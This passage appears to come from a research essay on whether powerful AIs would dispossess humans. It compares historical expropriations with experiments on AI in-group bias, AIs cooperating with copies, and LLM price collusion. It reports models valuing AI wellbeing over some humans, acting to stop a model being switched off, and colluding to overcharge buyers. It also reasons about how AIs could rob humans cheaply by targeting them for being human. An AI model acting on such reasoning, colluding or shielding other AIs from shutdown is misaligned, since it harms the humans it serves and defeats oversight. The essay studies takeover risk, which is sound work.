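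As in the coalition models, rivalry between European powers protected some tribes while one side had a use for them. Around the Great Lakes, tribes and colonists had to accommodate each other while neither could win by force, and tribes sold land partly to cement alliances with European powers. In a London Review of Books review of Stuart Banner's history of these sales, Eric Foner writes that American independence greatly weakened the tribes' bargaining power, because London had tried to avoid conflict with them.

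### Is conquest a fair comparison?

A common legal order explains less of this history than Assadi suggests. Tlaxcala had no law in common with Spain before 1519 and still kept much of what it owned, while the Cherokee had treaties and a Supreme Court ruling and lost nearly all their eastern land. The conquerors' need for the conquered fits the four cases better. It also fits Kades's observation that the French, who bought furs from expert native trappers, had more peaceful relations with the tribes than the British, whose farms destroyed the forests where tribes hunted. Humans who lived only off their property would be closer to the position of the tribes who lived near the British.

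Still, none of these conquerors had kept their savings for generations in the same companies and banks as the people they conquered. Assadi expects AIs to do this with humans, so cases where one group dispossessed another under a shared legal order are a better test of whether such an order would restrain AIs.

Assadi's claim that removing the Cherokee was irrational is hard to defend. He argues that it worsened later wars by making other tribes distrust American promises. Battles became more common afterwards, but tribes kept signing treaties, perhaps because they had few alternatives. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre, and according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* the government failed to pay. They went to war over it in 1862 and lost. By the end of the nineteenth century, the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes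 with Native Americans, and Wooster, in *Military-Indian Conflict*, puts its losses at over 4,000 regular soldiers killed, wounded or missing. Those losses were serious, but the country gained much of a continent, and the Georgians who won Cherokee farms in the lottery bore almost none of the burden of the wars.

The removals also did not make other Americans afraid to invest in land. In 1836 the federal government sold about 20 million acres, some of which the Choctaw and Creeks had recently given up under pressure. Buyers evidently trusted their new titles, even though the previous owners' rights had proved worthless. In the earlier calculation, this would put the cost *c* of lost confidence close to zero for the group that did the taking. A white farmer in Alabama could be sure that he would not lose his land as the Creeks had, because he was not a Creek. An AI buying a human's land could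 feel equally safe only if it was sure that the human had lost it for being human rather than for being idle, since an AI could also be idle.

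## When have groups been dispossessed under a legal order they shared?

If the "could be next" argument is right, robbing one group should frighten other owners under the same law into investing less, even though nobody has touched their property.

In Russia from 1918 to 1921, Assadi's main example, the government attacked nearly all property at once. In most other well-known cases, the takers targeted a narrower group, such as members of one race or people without written title.

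### Russia's attack on property in general

Historians call the economic policy of the Bolsheviks, the communist party that seized power in Russia in late 1917, War Communism. *Russia’s Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) describes how the party first seized the nobility's estates, the church's treasures and the banks, then took large industry in June 1918. By November 1920 the state owned even workshops with one or two workers. The party also suppressed private trade in food, requisitioned grain from peasants and printed money. By August 1921 it took more than 80,000 roubles to buy what one rouble had bought before the First World War.

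The results Assadi listed on AXRP agree fairly well with Harrison and Markevich's estimates of output and wages, and with the population counts in Koenker's *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War* (1985).

| Measure | Assadi | Economic historians |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | Down 80% | Large-scale industry down 83% from 1913 to 1920, all industry down about 75% |
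| Harvest | Grain down 40% | All agricultural output down 50% from 1913 to 1920, and 55% by 1921 |
| Urban wages | Down about two-thirds | Money wages down 96% in real terms, but factories also paid in goods |
| Population of Moscow and Petrograd | Down almost 60% | Down just over 60% from 1917 to 1920 |

The size of the collapse is clearer than its cause. By 1917, the world war had already cut large-scale industry to 73% and agriculture to 80% of their 1913 levels. Compared with 1917, large-scale industry was down about 77% by 1920 and agriculture about 44% by 1921, when bad weather made a poor harvest worse. The emptying of the cities is weaker evidence about property. According to Siegelbaum's *Depopulation of the Cities*, Petrograd's industrial workforce fell from 406,000 in January 1917 to 123,000 by mid-1920, but many workers left to find food. Samara and Rostov-on-Don, which were closer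 to grain supplies, grew between 1910 and 1920.

In a short account of the same research, Harrison doubts that the civil war alone explains the economic decline, because the economy shrank fastest in 1918 and fighting became widespread only in 1919. As a rough comparison, between 1917 and 1919 peasants cut their sowings by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12% in provinces without it, so something besides combat was discouraging farmers everywhere. Harrison and Markevich think confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they add that there is no definitive study yet. Peasants also had less reason to grow a surplus because the shops had almost nothing to sell them.

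The order in which people lost their property fits Assadi's warning closely. Peasants gained first, when village communities divided up the nobles' estates. By early summer 1918, the government was taking the peasants' grain. It initially blamed hoarding on the kulaks, a minority of richer peasants, but soon imposed quotas on whole villages. Within a year, many peasants who had profited from the robbery of the nobles were victims themselves.

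The Soviet constitution of July 1918 denied the vote to people who lived on interest or rent, and included the motto that those who do not work shall not eat. Bolshevik officials could easily stretch a label such as "exploiter" from a prince to a peasant with a spare cow, and could have stretched a label based on race less easily. Assadi remarked on AXRP that a rule allowing AIs to rob the useless would echo War Communism. Both retired AIs and humans living on their property in 2100 would fit the constitution's description exactly.

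Most of the harm fell on people who had not chosen the policy. National income per head in 1921 was 37% of its 1913 level, but by then the Bolsheviks had won the civil war. They gave up requisitioning only when sailors at the Kronstadt naval base and peasants in Tambov province rebelled. AIs that led a coalition against humans might be equally slow to notice losses that fell on other AIs.

### Slavery and the property of everyone else

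In the United States, strong property rights for some people coexisted with slavery for generations. In 1860, white Americans held almost four million people as slaves, about a third of the population of the slave states. Enslaved people had no legal right to own anything or to keep what they earned. Slave status depended on descent. A Virginia law of 1662 gave children the status of their mother, and southern courts generally presumed that a black person was a slave unless someone proved otherwise.

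Slavery did not make white owners afraid for their land or savings. Planters borrowed against the people they held, and northern banks and textile mills profited from the cotton. By 1860 the market value of enslaved people was around $3 billion, more than Americans had invested in railways and factories together. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court used the constitutional protection of property to strike down a federal ban on slavery in the western territories. It also ruled that black Americans could not be US citizens.

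In *Dispossession* (2022), the law professor Munshi argues that taking from racial groups is a continuing function of American property law, although the law's defenders disavow it. Assadi argues that every complex economy depends on secure property rights. The antebellum South is consistent with that claim, but its economy needed those rights only for the people who ran it. The courts that protected their farms also returned people who had escaped slavery to them.

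Slavery endangered free people only if they shared the victims' race, so the "could be next" argument does apply to the nearly half a million free black Americans in 1860. In most southern states they could own land, and a few became rich. But most of those states did not let them testify against whites, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered them to leave or face enslavement.

The cost to white southerners is hard to measure. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that free people in the South had an average income of about $150 in 1860, compared with $142 in the North. Including enslaved people lowers the southern average to $103. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which is about AIs that work without owning their labour, warns that unfree labour creates problems for sustained growth. But those problems come from forcing people to work, so AIs would not face them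 if they robbed humans who did no work.

Two centuries after the Virginia law, white Americans fought each other over slavery. The Civil War killed roughly 700,000 people and halved output in the Confederacy, and the victors freed the slaves without compensating their owners. For most of those two centuries, an AI in the slaveholders' position that planned only a few decades ahead would have judged slavery safe.

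### Germany after 1933

About half a million Jews lived in Germany in 1933, less than 1% of the population. They had been equal citizens since 1871 and used the same courts, banks and stock exchange as everyone else. The Nazi government organised boycotts of Jewish firms, pressed their owners to sell cheaply and dismissed Jewish officials. In 1935 it defined Jews mainly by their grandparents' religion, which nobody could change. After the pogrom of November 1938 it imposed a levy of a billion marks on Jews, and from 1941 it took whatever deported Jews left behind.

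The shared legal order made the robbery easier. In 1938 the German government required Jews to declare any wealth above 5,000 marks. The declarations, including those from newly annexed Austria, came to about 7 billion marks after debts. Tax offices knew where the owners lived, banks earned commissions by arranging sales, and land registries recorded the new owners. German officials and bankers separated Jews' financial claims from other people's with the ordinary tools of a modern economy, and AIs would presumably do it faster. This is evidence against the argument that AIs would not unite against humans because the two groups' loans and shares would be too entangled to separate.

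*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) compares large companies that lost senior Jewish managers to the persecution after 1933 with companies that didn't. Those that lost managers suffered lasting falls in share prices, dividends and returns on assets. The total loss in market value was about 1.8% of Germany's gross national product. Losing managers who were well educated or had links to other firms was especially damaging. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger say the firms could not adequately replace the managers they had lost.

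This is the best econometric evidence from any of the five cases, but it measures the effect of losing people's work. If all German shareholders had become more afraid of confiscation, share prices would have fallen in both groups of companies, and comparing the groups would not have revealed it. So the study can't show whether robbing Jews made other Germans feel that their own property was less secure. If AI systems dispossessed idle humans, the loss the study measures would be close to zero, because no AI firm would be relying on a human manager.

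Other evidence suggests that non-Jewish investors stayed fairly confident. In the mid-1930s private investors bought the government's shares in several large banks, a steel group and shipping lines. Political opponents had more to fear. The Nazis seized the property of trade unions in 1933, and made the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers give up control of his companies. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped to finance the party, lost his fortune after he opposed the war and fled in 1939. Like Niemöller, he supported the regime at first and became a victim because he broke with it. Businessmen who obeyed mostly kept what they had and could often buy Jewish property at a discount.

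Assadi attributes the Holocaust to irrational ideology, which he doesn't expect in the misaligned AIs that people usually worry about. Ideology may explain the murder of six million people better than it explains the theft of property. A man could buy a deported family's furniture at auction without any ideology, because he wanted cheap furniture and believed nobody would take it back.

### Uganda in 1972

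Uganda's Asians were mostly descendants of people who had come from British India as traders, clerks and labourers. They made up about 1% of the population but ran much of its trade and industry. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave. Many held British passports, but others were Ugandan citizens, whose papers officials often refused to accept. Amin's government gave away more than 5,000 of their businesses and farms, many to soldiers and political allies who had never run a business or farm.

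The robbery spread beyond Uganda's Asians. In December 1972 Amin took over British-owned tea estates and companies, and over the following years his soldiers often seized what they wanted from Africans. Manufacturing fell by more than half during the decade. Sugar production, which two Asian families had dominated, almost ceased.

It is hard to say how much of this the expulsion caused, because Amin's regime also killed perhaps 300,000 people, printed money to cover its spending and went to war with Tanzania in 1978. As in Germany, part of the loss came from driving out people who knew how to run things. Later governments invited the Asians back and returned many of their properties, partly because they wanted the owners' skills and capital, and partly to reassure foreign lenders and investors. The second motive gives the shared-law view some support, since outsiders had evidently treated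 the seizures as a warning. AIs that had taken humans' property might return it to reassure lenders and investors, but they would be unlikely to do so for the owners' skills and capital.

### English enclosure

Under the system of open fields and commons, many English villagers could graze a cow or gather fuel on land they did not own outright. Enclosure replaced those shared uses with private plots. Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts between 1604 and 1914, most after 1750. They covered 6.8 million acres, around a fifth of England.

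An enclosure act usually passed if the owners of three-quarters or more of the land by value supported it, however many smaller owners objected. Commissioners then surveyed the parish and gave each recognised owner a compact plot. Those with a legal right of common got some land in exchange, but often too little to keep a cow, and many sold it to avoid the expense of fencing. Cottagers who had used the common only by custom typically got nothing. The losers were distinguished by their lack of a title that the commissioners would accept, not by any marker of birth.

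Larger owners gained, and their property became more secure because an enclosed field had one owner and clear boundaries. The economists Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found in 2022 that parliamentary enclosure led to significantly higher crop yields and more unequal landholding. The size of the gain in yields is still disputed. Robert Allen, an economic historian, argues that farmers in the open fields had already achieved much of the improvement without enclosure.

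Critics and defenders of the shared-law view both cite enclosure. One critic argued that the economy did well while the elite impoverished much of the country, and that AIs could do the same to humans. A defender replied that enclosure probably raised food production, and that every social class was better off by the late nineteenth century. But the gains reached workers slowly. By Allen's estimate, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Workers eventually gained because industry needed their labour, and humans in 2100 could not count on their labour being needed.

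Enclosure is in one respect the most worrying precedent for humans, because the takers didn't have to break the law or suspend it for anybody. They used a procedure that treated vague claims as worth less than precise ones, and the poor held mostly vague claims. Humans would hold clear titles to land and shares, but AIs could lawfully start by taking things to which humans have weaker claims, such as clean air, public roads or a state pension that a legislature can cut.

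### Aristocrats who stayed rich

British aristocrats were rentiers who kept a great deal of wealth after the economy stopped depending on them. Cheap grain from America drove down English farm rents from the late 1870s, and aristocrats lost their hold on politics over the following decades. Yet by one 2019 estimate, the aristocracy and landed gentry still owned about 30% of England. The Duke of Westminster, who inherited an estate worth about £9 billion in 2016, owes much of his wealth to ancestors whose fields became the London districts of Mayfair and Belgravia.

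Voters did take some of the aristocrats' wealth, mainly through inheritance tax. The top rate was 8% in 1894, 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. A family could lose most of an estate within a generation if its members died in an unfavourable order, but might pay little if it used trusts and gave property away early. These taxes applied to rich factory owners too, so people who owned no land also resisted every increase. Parliament also introduced taxes on land values in 1910, but repealed them in 1920.

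In Ireland, landlords lived among tenants who mostly regarded them as foreign, and who sometimes attacked their agents or refused to pay rent. Yet under an act of 1903, the British government lent the tenants the money to buy the land and paid the landlords a 12% bonus on top of the price. The landlords had friends in that government, which enforced the law and could afford the loans. Humans might hope for a similarly partial and compensated loss if AIs wanted their land.

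British aristocrats had two protections that humans may lack. They kept political power long after they lost their economic importance, since the House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. Newly rich people could also join them. Brewers and bankers bought country houses, married into old families and received titles, so many of the people who might have taken the aristocracy's property hoped to belong to it. AIs wouldn't have that incentive, because they couldn't become human.

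The Russian nobility were also rentiers with good legal titles, but they lost everything in 1917 and 1918, within living memory of the serfdom that had supported them. Britain and Russia, each taken alone, would lead to opposite conclusions about whether an obsolete landowning class is fairly safe.

### How far did the fear spread?

Owners outside the targeted group had good reason to be afraid in Russia and Uganda, but mostly seem to have felt secure in the American South, Germany and England. This may be because the takers in those three places had defined more precisely who would lose. Slave status in the South passed from mother to child, so a planter knew he was exempt, and a German shareholder could check parish registers to see whether his grandparents made him Jewish under the law. A Russian peasant, however, couldn't know whether officials would call him a kulak, and a Ugandan shopkeeper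 couldn't know what the soldiers would want next. The size of the victim group doesn't explain the difference, since enslaved people were a third of the southern population and Asians were about 1% of Uganda's.

If that is right, AIs that wanted to rob humans with little loss to themselves would pass a law that targeted owners for being human, not for being idle or inefficient, and would stick to it.

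The contrast between Russia and the other cases is probably smaller than it looks. The Bolsheviks suppressed trade and wrecked the currency during a civil war, and each of these would have done great damage even if every owner had kept his property. The German figure of 1.8% also covers only the value of some large companies, while the Russian figures cover the whole country's output.

None of the five cases provides a separate estimate of lost confidence, the cost that matters most if humans do no work. If it came to 2% of each AI's wealth, then by the break-even calculation used earlier, AIs would gain from expropriation if humans owned more than about 2% of everything. The loss might be larger, but the evidence from the South, Germany and England gives little reason to expect that.

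Defenders of the shared-law view could answer that AIs would look further ahead than a German investor in 1936. By 1946, Allied bombs had destroyed many of the factories he had invested in, and the Soviet authorities were confiscating large estates in the east regardless of who owned them. The government that had protected his property while robbing his Jewish neighbours had also started the war that ruined him. Owners may be wise to fear a ruler who is willing to rob any group, even if they are sure they don't share the trait that singled out the victims. But that danger depends on the ruler's character, and AIs that could inspect each other's minds might be satisfied that a partner in robbing humans had no wish to start a wider war.

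### The expropriations that never happened

Historians record expropriations but seldom record the occasions when a majority could have robbed a minority but didn't, so five cases of dispossession can't show how often it happens. Uganda's expulsion of its Asian minority became famous, while events in neighbouring Kenya and Tanzania did not. Kenya also had a prosperous Asian minority and politicians who resented it. From 1967 the government required non-citizens to get work permits and trading licences, and many Asians left, but there was no general seizure of their property. Tanzania nationalised larger rented buildings in 1971 under a law that named no race, although most of the owners were Asian.

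The missing cases also make robbing a minority look less costly than it would be on average. Suppose it would cost the majority 10% of its wealth in half of all countries and 1% in the other half. If the minority owns 5% of all wealth, taking it would make the majority about 5% richer before those costs. Rulers who can judge the cost will rob only where it is 1%. A historian who studied every recorded case would then conclude that robbing a minority costs 1%, when the average across all countries is 5.5%. Fear of the consequences would protect minorities in half of all countries, but the historian would have no robberies to study there.

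Rulers also misjudge costs, as Amin and the Bolsheviks did, so the bias is less clear-cut than this suggests. Small losses create a bias in the other direction because they often go unrecorded. There is hardly any trace in the records of a cottager who lost the grazing for his cow and had no claim that the enclosure commissioners recognised, or of a Kenyan shopkeeper who sold cheaply because he expected to lose his licence.

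## Do present AI systems favour other AIs over people?

White southerners in 1850 and most German shareholders in 1936 could watch others being robbed without much fear of being next, because everyone already knew who belonged to which group. AIs would be in the same position only if "AI" also worked as a group identity. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can choose products, divide points and set prices, so researchers have begun to test whether they treat AIs better than people.

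Such tests are easy to misread because an AI may favour another AI for several reasons. Suppose a shopping agent must choose between identical bicycles, one sold by a woman and the other by an AI, each with an advertisement the seller wrote, and it buys from the AI. It may prefer the AI's writing style, in which case the woman could win the sale by having a chatbot write her advertisement. It may favour its own model, in which case it would also choose that model over other companies' AIs. It may be colluding with the seller for a share of the profit, as it would with any human who offered the same terms. Or it may favour AIs as such, and choose any AI over any human even if the advertisements were identical. Only this last explanation directly supports the united-side view.

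### A taste for AI prose

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five language models compare two texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a language model, and recommend one. The texts described 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the same five models wrote new descriptions from that list. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

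The models might have chosen the AI's text because it was better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written what.

| How often they chose the AI's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, text by GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, text by GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, text by GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, text by GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
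| Films, text by GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, text by GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very wide for products and disappears for films that GPT-3.5 described. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item, so they are a rough guide to what people in general would choose.

Nobody told the models who had written which text either. The experiment therefore measures their response to a style, and a person who lets GPT-4 write the advertisement would get the same advantage as an AI. Laurito and colleagues partly accept this when they warn of a "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for an AI writer to avoid losing sales. They also warn that if AI agents start trading for themselves, the preference could gradually push humans out of the market. That would cost humans income, but it wouldn't give AIs a reason to take what humans already own.

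If each model preferred its own writing, the preference would divide AIs instead of uniting them. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, looked for this in the same data, which contain 21,828 valid choices. After allowing for differences in how attractively models write and how much they like AI text, Żatuchin compared how often models chose their own text over the human one with how often they chose another model's. For products the rates were 78.8% and 77.5%. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), which may well be chance. The test had a 97% chance of detecting an advantage of five points. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

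Żatuchin concludes that the five models share one taste. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. However, anyone can recompute the figures from public data. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Other experiments have found models favouring themselves. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, Jiannan Xu of the University of Maryland found that models screening job applicants may prefer résumés written by the same model to those written by humans or competing AIs. Żatuchin's survey suggests that the effect varies widely. When 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers, eight favoured their own and nine marked their own down. In another experiment, models that never judged their own work still scored others from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.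 If these effects grew, AIs would be more likely to split by model family than to unite.

The survey includes one result about labels rather than style, in which telling a model that an answer was its own was enough to change the score it gave. An AI deciding whose property to respect would see a name in a land registry, not a sample of the owner's writing, so experiments with labels resemble that decision more closely than experiments with style.

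### When the label says "human"

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary. Language models have learned something similar from human writing. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, favoured the group called "we" and disparaged outsiders. So did some of the assistants. But "we" in human writing usually means a nation, a party or a football team, so the results don't show whether a model would count other AIs as part of its own group.

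Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and in one condition divided them at random into two groups. Each agent shared out points between two others and received none itself. In one version of the task, an even split gave both recipients 12 points. When one recipient belonged to the agent's own group and the other didn't, the average choice was close to an option that gave 15 points to the member and 9 to the outsider. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents stayed near the even split. The agents also favoured their own group in two other versions of the task, and the differences were statistically significant in all three.

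In the other condition, Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. The favouritism that an arbitrary label had produced between groups of AIs disappeared. In all three versions, the agents divided points between an agent and a human about as evenly as between two members of one group.

This is the most direct evidence so far on whether AIs favour other AIs as such, and it goes against the view that they would unite against humans, but it is limited. Wang and colleagues used one small model, and their instructions described each agent as a pupil at a boarding school, with a name, hobbies and a personality. An agent playing a schoolchild may not have treated its own group as AIs. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which overrode a deeper tendency to favour its own group. If so, the result depends on what developers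 teach their models and could change with the next one.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure what models value by having them choose between many pairs of outcomes and inferring how much weight each outcome carried. They argue that the choices are coherent enough to count as a system of values. They also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. This looks more like favouring AIs as such, but the models had to pick one of two outcomes and couldn't say they were indifferent. A ranking that places AIs above some people and below others also doesn't separate AIs from humans as groups. In other tests, models acted to stop people from switching off another model, which may show loyalty to AIs or a general habit of protecting whoever seems to be in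 danger.

### Playing against humans, AIs and copies

In economic games, researchers can change what they tell a model about its partner and keep everything else the same. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be 50 and the best guess about 33. Players who expect the others to guess 33 should guess 22, and players who expect 22 should go lower still. Perfectly rational players who trust each other's reasoning all guess 0.

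Kim tested 28 models 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: "humans", "other AI models" and AIs "like you". 21 of the models clearly changed their guesses depending on the opponent. Their typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs, a very large difference (2.58 standard deviations). On average, they guessed slightly lower still against AIs like themselves.

Kim describes this as self-awareness, but the models may just have read about the game. Human players most often guess between 22 and 33, so 20 is a sensible guess against them. Expecting someone to play badly also doesn't imply wishing them harm. The result still matters for the united-side view because it shows that many models already sort opponents into humans and AIs when predicting their choices. AIs can agree on a focal point without liking each other, but they do need to predict each other.

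*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models play differently when told that their partner is a copy of themselves rather than "another AI agent". In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points apiece and decided how much to put into a common pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. Telling a model that it faced itself changed its contribution by up to 4 points, but not in a consistent direction. Most models contributed less when playing a supposed copy than when playing another AI if they were instructed to pursue the common good, and more if they were instructed to be selfish. Many of the differences shrank or reversed when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions. The experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it tests whether models favour their own copies, not whether they favour AIs over people.

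A model may also cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more points whatever the other does. But suppose a model assigns probability *b* to its partner making the same choice as it does, and otherwise expects the partner to defect. Cooperating then gives the model 2*b* points on average and defecting gives it 1, so cooperating is better if *b* is above one half.

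In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a game of this kind. Without any information about the partner, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Kundu and colleagues then told each model how similar its partner was, as a percentage score. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came before 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

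In their written reasoning, the models nearly always mentioned their own gain and seldom mentioned the good of both players. Kundu and colleagues also cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason as it did, not on whether the two were the same model. So these models cooperated because they expected to benefit, not out of loyalty to their own kind.

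This self-interested cooperation could still produce a coalition that excludes humans. When Kundu and colleagues compared the real answers and reasoning of five models from four companies, most of the similarity scores were between 62% and 99%. The main exception was a very hard exam on which the models often gave different answers. If AIs cooperate with whoever reasons as they do, the coalition might include most present models but not humans. But it might also exclude an old AI that reasoned differently from newer ones, which would then have the same cause for worry as before. Kundu and colleagues compared AIs only with other AIs, so we don't know how similar a model would judge a human to be.

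Present models are also easy to fool about similarity. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude cooperated even when the similarity score supposedly came from comparing coin tosses or dice rolls. An AI that trusted such a score could join a coalition with a partner that meant to cheat it. Cooperation also varies widely between developers' models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation (2026)* reports rates of 69% to 72% for Anthropic's models and 8% to 57% for Google's.

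*Do LLMs Beat Nash? (2026)* found that copies of one model could gain from knowing they were copies when both needed to make the same choice. When they needed to make different choices, this knowledge gave them no way to decide who should do what, and could even make them clash. For example, two copies might easily agree to seize a coastline but then both claim the harbour. A coin toss that both could see would decide who gets it, so this is more a weakness of present models than a lasting protection for humans.

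### Price-fixing with whoever is at hand

AIs can act together against outsiders without caring who the outsiders are. Several experiments have had language models set prices in simulated markets, where sellers can profit at the buyers' expense if none of them undercuts the rest. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 sellers reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) partly reproduced this with DeepSeek-V3.1, though its prices were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. One wording of the instructions led to significantly higher prices than another.

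AI firms can charge high prices without successfully colluding. In one experiment in *Sticky Collusion (2026)*, two AI firms would have charged $1.47 under competition and $1.93 at the monopoly price, which would have maximised their joint profit. Collusion, defined as prices within a set range around the monopoly price, formed in three of five markets. In the other two, the firms' prices stayed above the monopoly price. When a new AI firm replaced one of the colluders, the collusion ended, but buyers were no better off because the new firm opened with an even higher price.

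The same researchers ran a market with five AI sellers and five AI buyers, in which the sellers could chat privately and had a chief executive pressing them for profit. In four of five sessions, prices stayed close to the competitive level of $90. In the fifth they reached about $97, so any loyalty the sellers had to other AIs didn't stop them from overcharging the buyers by about 8%. Even sellers whose memory the researchers had wiped kept to the going price, because they could read it in the public record of trades.

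People collude in much the same way. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes (2026)* compared pricing rules that humans and language models designed for the same market. GLM-5 reached the highest prices of all when it could reason at length before answering. Most of the models settled on some form of tit-for-tat, which starts with a high price and then matches the competitor's last price. A seller can use that rule with any competitor, human or AI.

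Collusion gets harder as the group grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)*, the prices of three similar AI sellers converged by period 196 of a typical run, and those of four by period 531. With five sellers, prices hadn't converged after 1,000 periods, and the sellers' reasoning turned to the fear of being undercut. A coalition against humans would need far more than five members. But its members would probably be able to communicate, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions (2025)* found that AI sellers colluded more when they could send each other messages. Colluding often earned them less, which suggests they were not yet very good at it.

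Outside pressure also lowered prices in Garra's experiment. A warning against collusion lowered them somewhat, and making sellers expect to pay damages brought them close to the competitive level. A new competitor lowered them further. This mildly supports the shared-law view, since the sellers responded to penalties even though their values had not improved. But Garra set the penalties from outside the market, and AIs that held most of the power would have to impose them on one another.

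### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 with the slogan "A Social Network for AI Agents. Humans welcome to observe." It soon listed more than 2.8 million registered agents and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook (2026)*. People also used many of the agents as personal assistants or programmers. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph (2026)* recounts that journalists noticed how often the agents wrote about "my human" and about being watched. Some observers wondered whether AI agents were about to start developing independently.

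It is hard to know whether agents or people wrote the posts on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society? (2026)* describes the site as having no human users in the conversation. But *Let There Be Claws (2026)* reports weak or absent checks on whether an agent or a person ran an account, and *Form Without Function (2026)* cites a report by the security company Wiz that calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". An agent might also write a hostile post about humans because its owner had told it to, so we can't tell from the posts alone how much of the talk about humans was prompted by people. An analysis summarised in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities (2026)* found that the top tenth of posts received almost 97% of all upvotes, so a small number of people could have shaped what outsiders took to be the mood among AIs.

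The agents' ordinary behaviour is more informative than their most dramatic posts. *MoltNet (2026)* followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they sought approval, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others, though they rarely held a real conversation. AIs would need to be able to enforce norms on strangers to uphold property law, but they would need this ability just as much to keep a coalition against humans together.

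### From chat models to property owners

The models in these experiments owned nothing they could lose. Most played for points that had no value after the game, and many had no memory of earlier games. Such a model has no savings to protect and nothing to gain by taking a human's house. The experiments therefore can't test the main argument on either side, because both arguments concern what AIs with lasting goals would do to protect or increase what they have.

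The habits that the experiments found may not last either. The even-handedness towards humans in Wang's experiment probably came from training, and by 2100 AIs may be training their own successors. The preference for AI prose could also fade, for instance if developers trained models to ignore style. Reasoning from similarity may last longer. Kundu and colleagues report that when Anthropic evaluated its Claude Opus 4.7 model, more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. This theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If that trend continues, later AIs may find it easier to cooperate with each other, whether to keep the law or to break it.

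A coalition needs only shared expectations and a profit, so even perfect evidence that AIs feel no loyalty to each other would not refute the united-side view. Such evidence would remove one reason to expect a coalition to form against humans in particular. The collusion experiments suggest that, without such a reason, AIs might exploit other AIs as readily as they would humans.

An experiment could test the dispute more directly by letting AI players earn and save over many rounds, with each becoming less productive as it aged. The players could vote to confiscate the savings of idle humans, idle AIs or working humans, and the researchers would measure how much everyone else went on investing. If investment fell as sharply after idle humans lost their savings as after idle AIs did, the players would be treating idleness as the reason for the confiscation, as the shared-law view predicts.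 If it fell only when the victims were AIs, the players would be treating the human victims as targeted for being human.

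## How do the pace of AI progress and the number of model families matter?

Assadi thinks AIs are most likely to rob humans if an extremely powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. If many different AIs develop gradually and join organisations alongside humans, he expects them to leave human property alone, just as Amazon leaves the ice-cream seller's cart alone. His critics agree that pace and variety matter, but they expect progress to be fast and most AIs to be copies of a few models.

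### Bargaining with a side that is getting stronger

War destroys things that both sides want, so rational enemies can usually find a deal that suits both better than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the reasons they sometimes fail, and Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies them to humans and AIs. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and the war destroys a fifth of it. Fighting would leave each side with 40% of the original total on average, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

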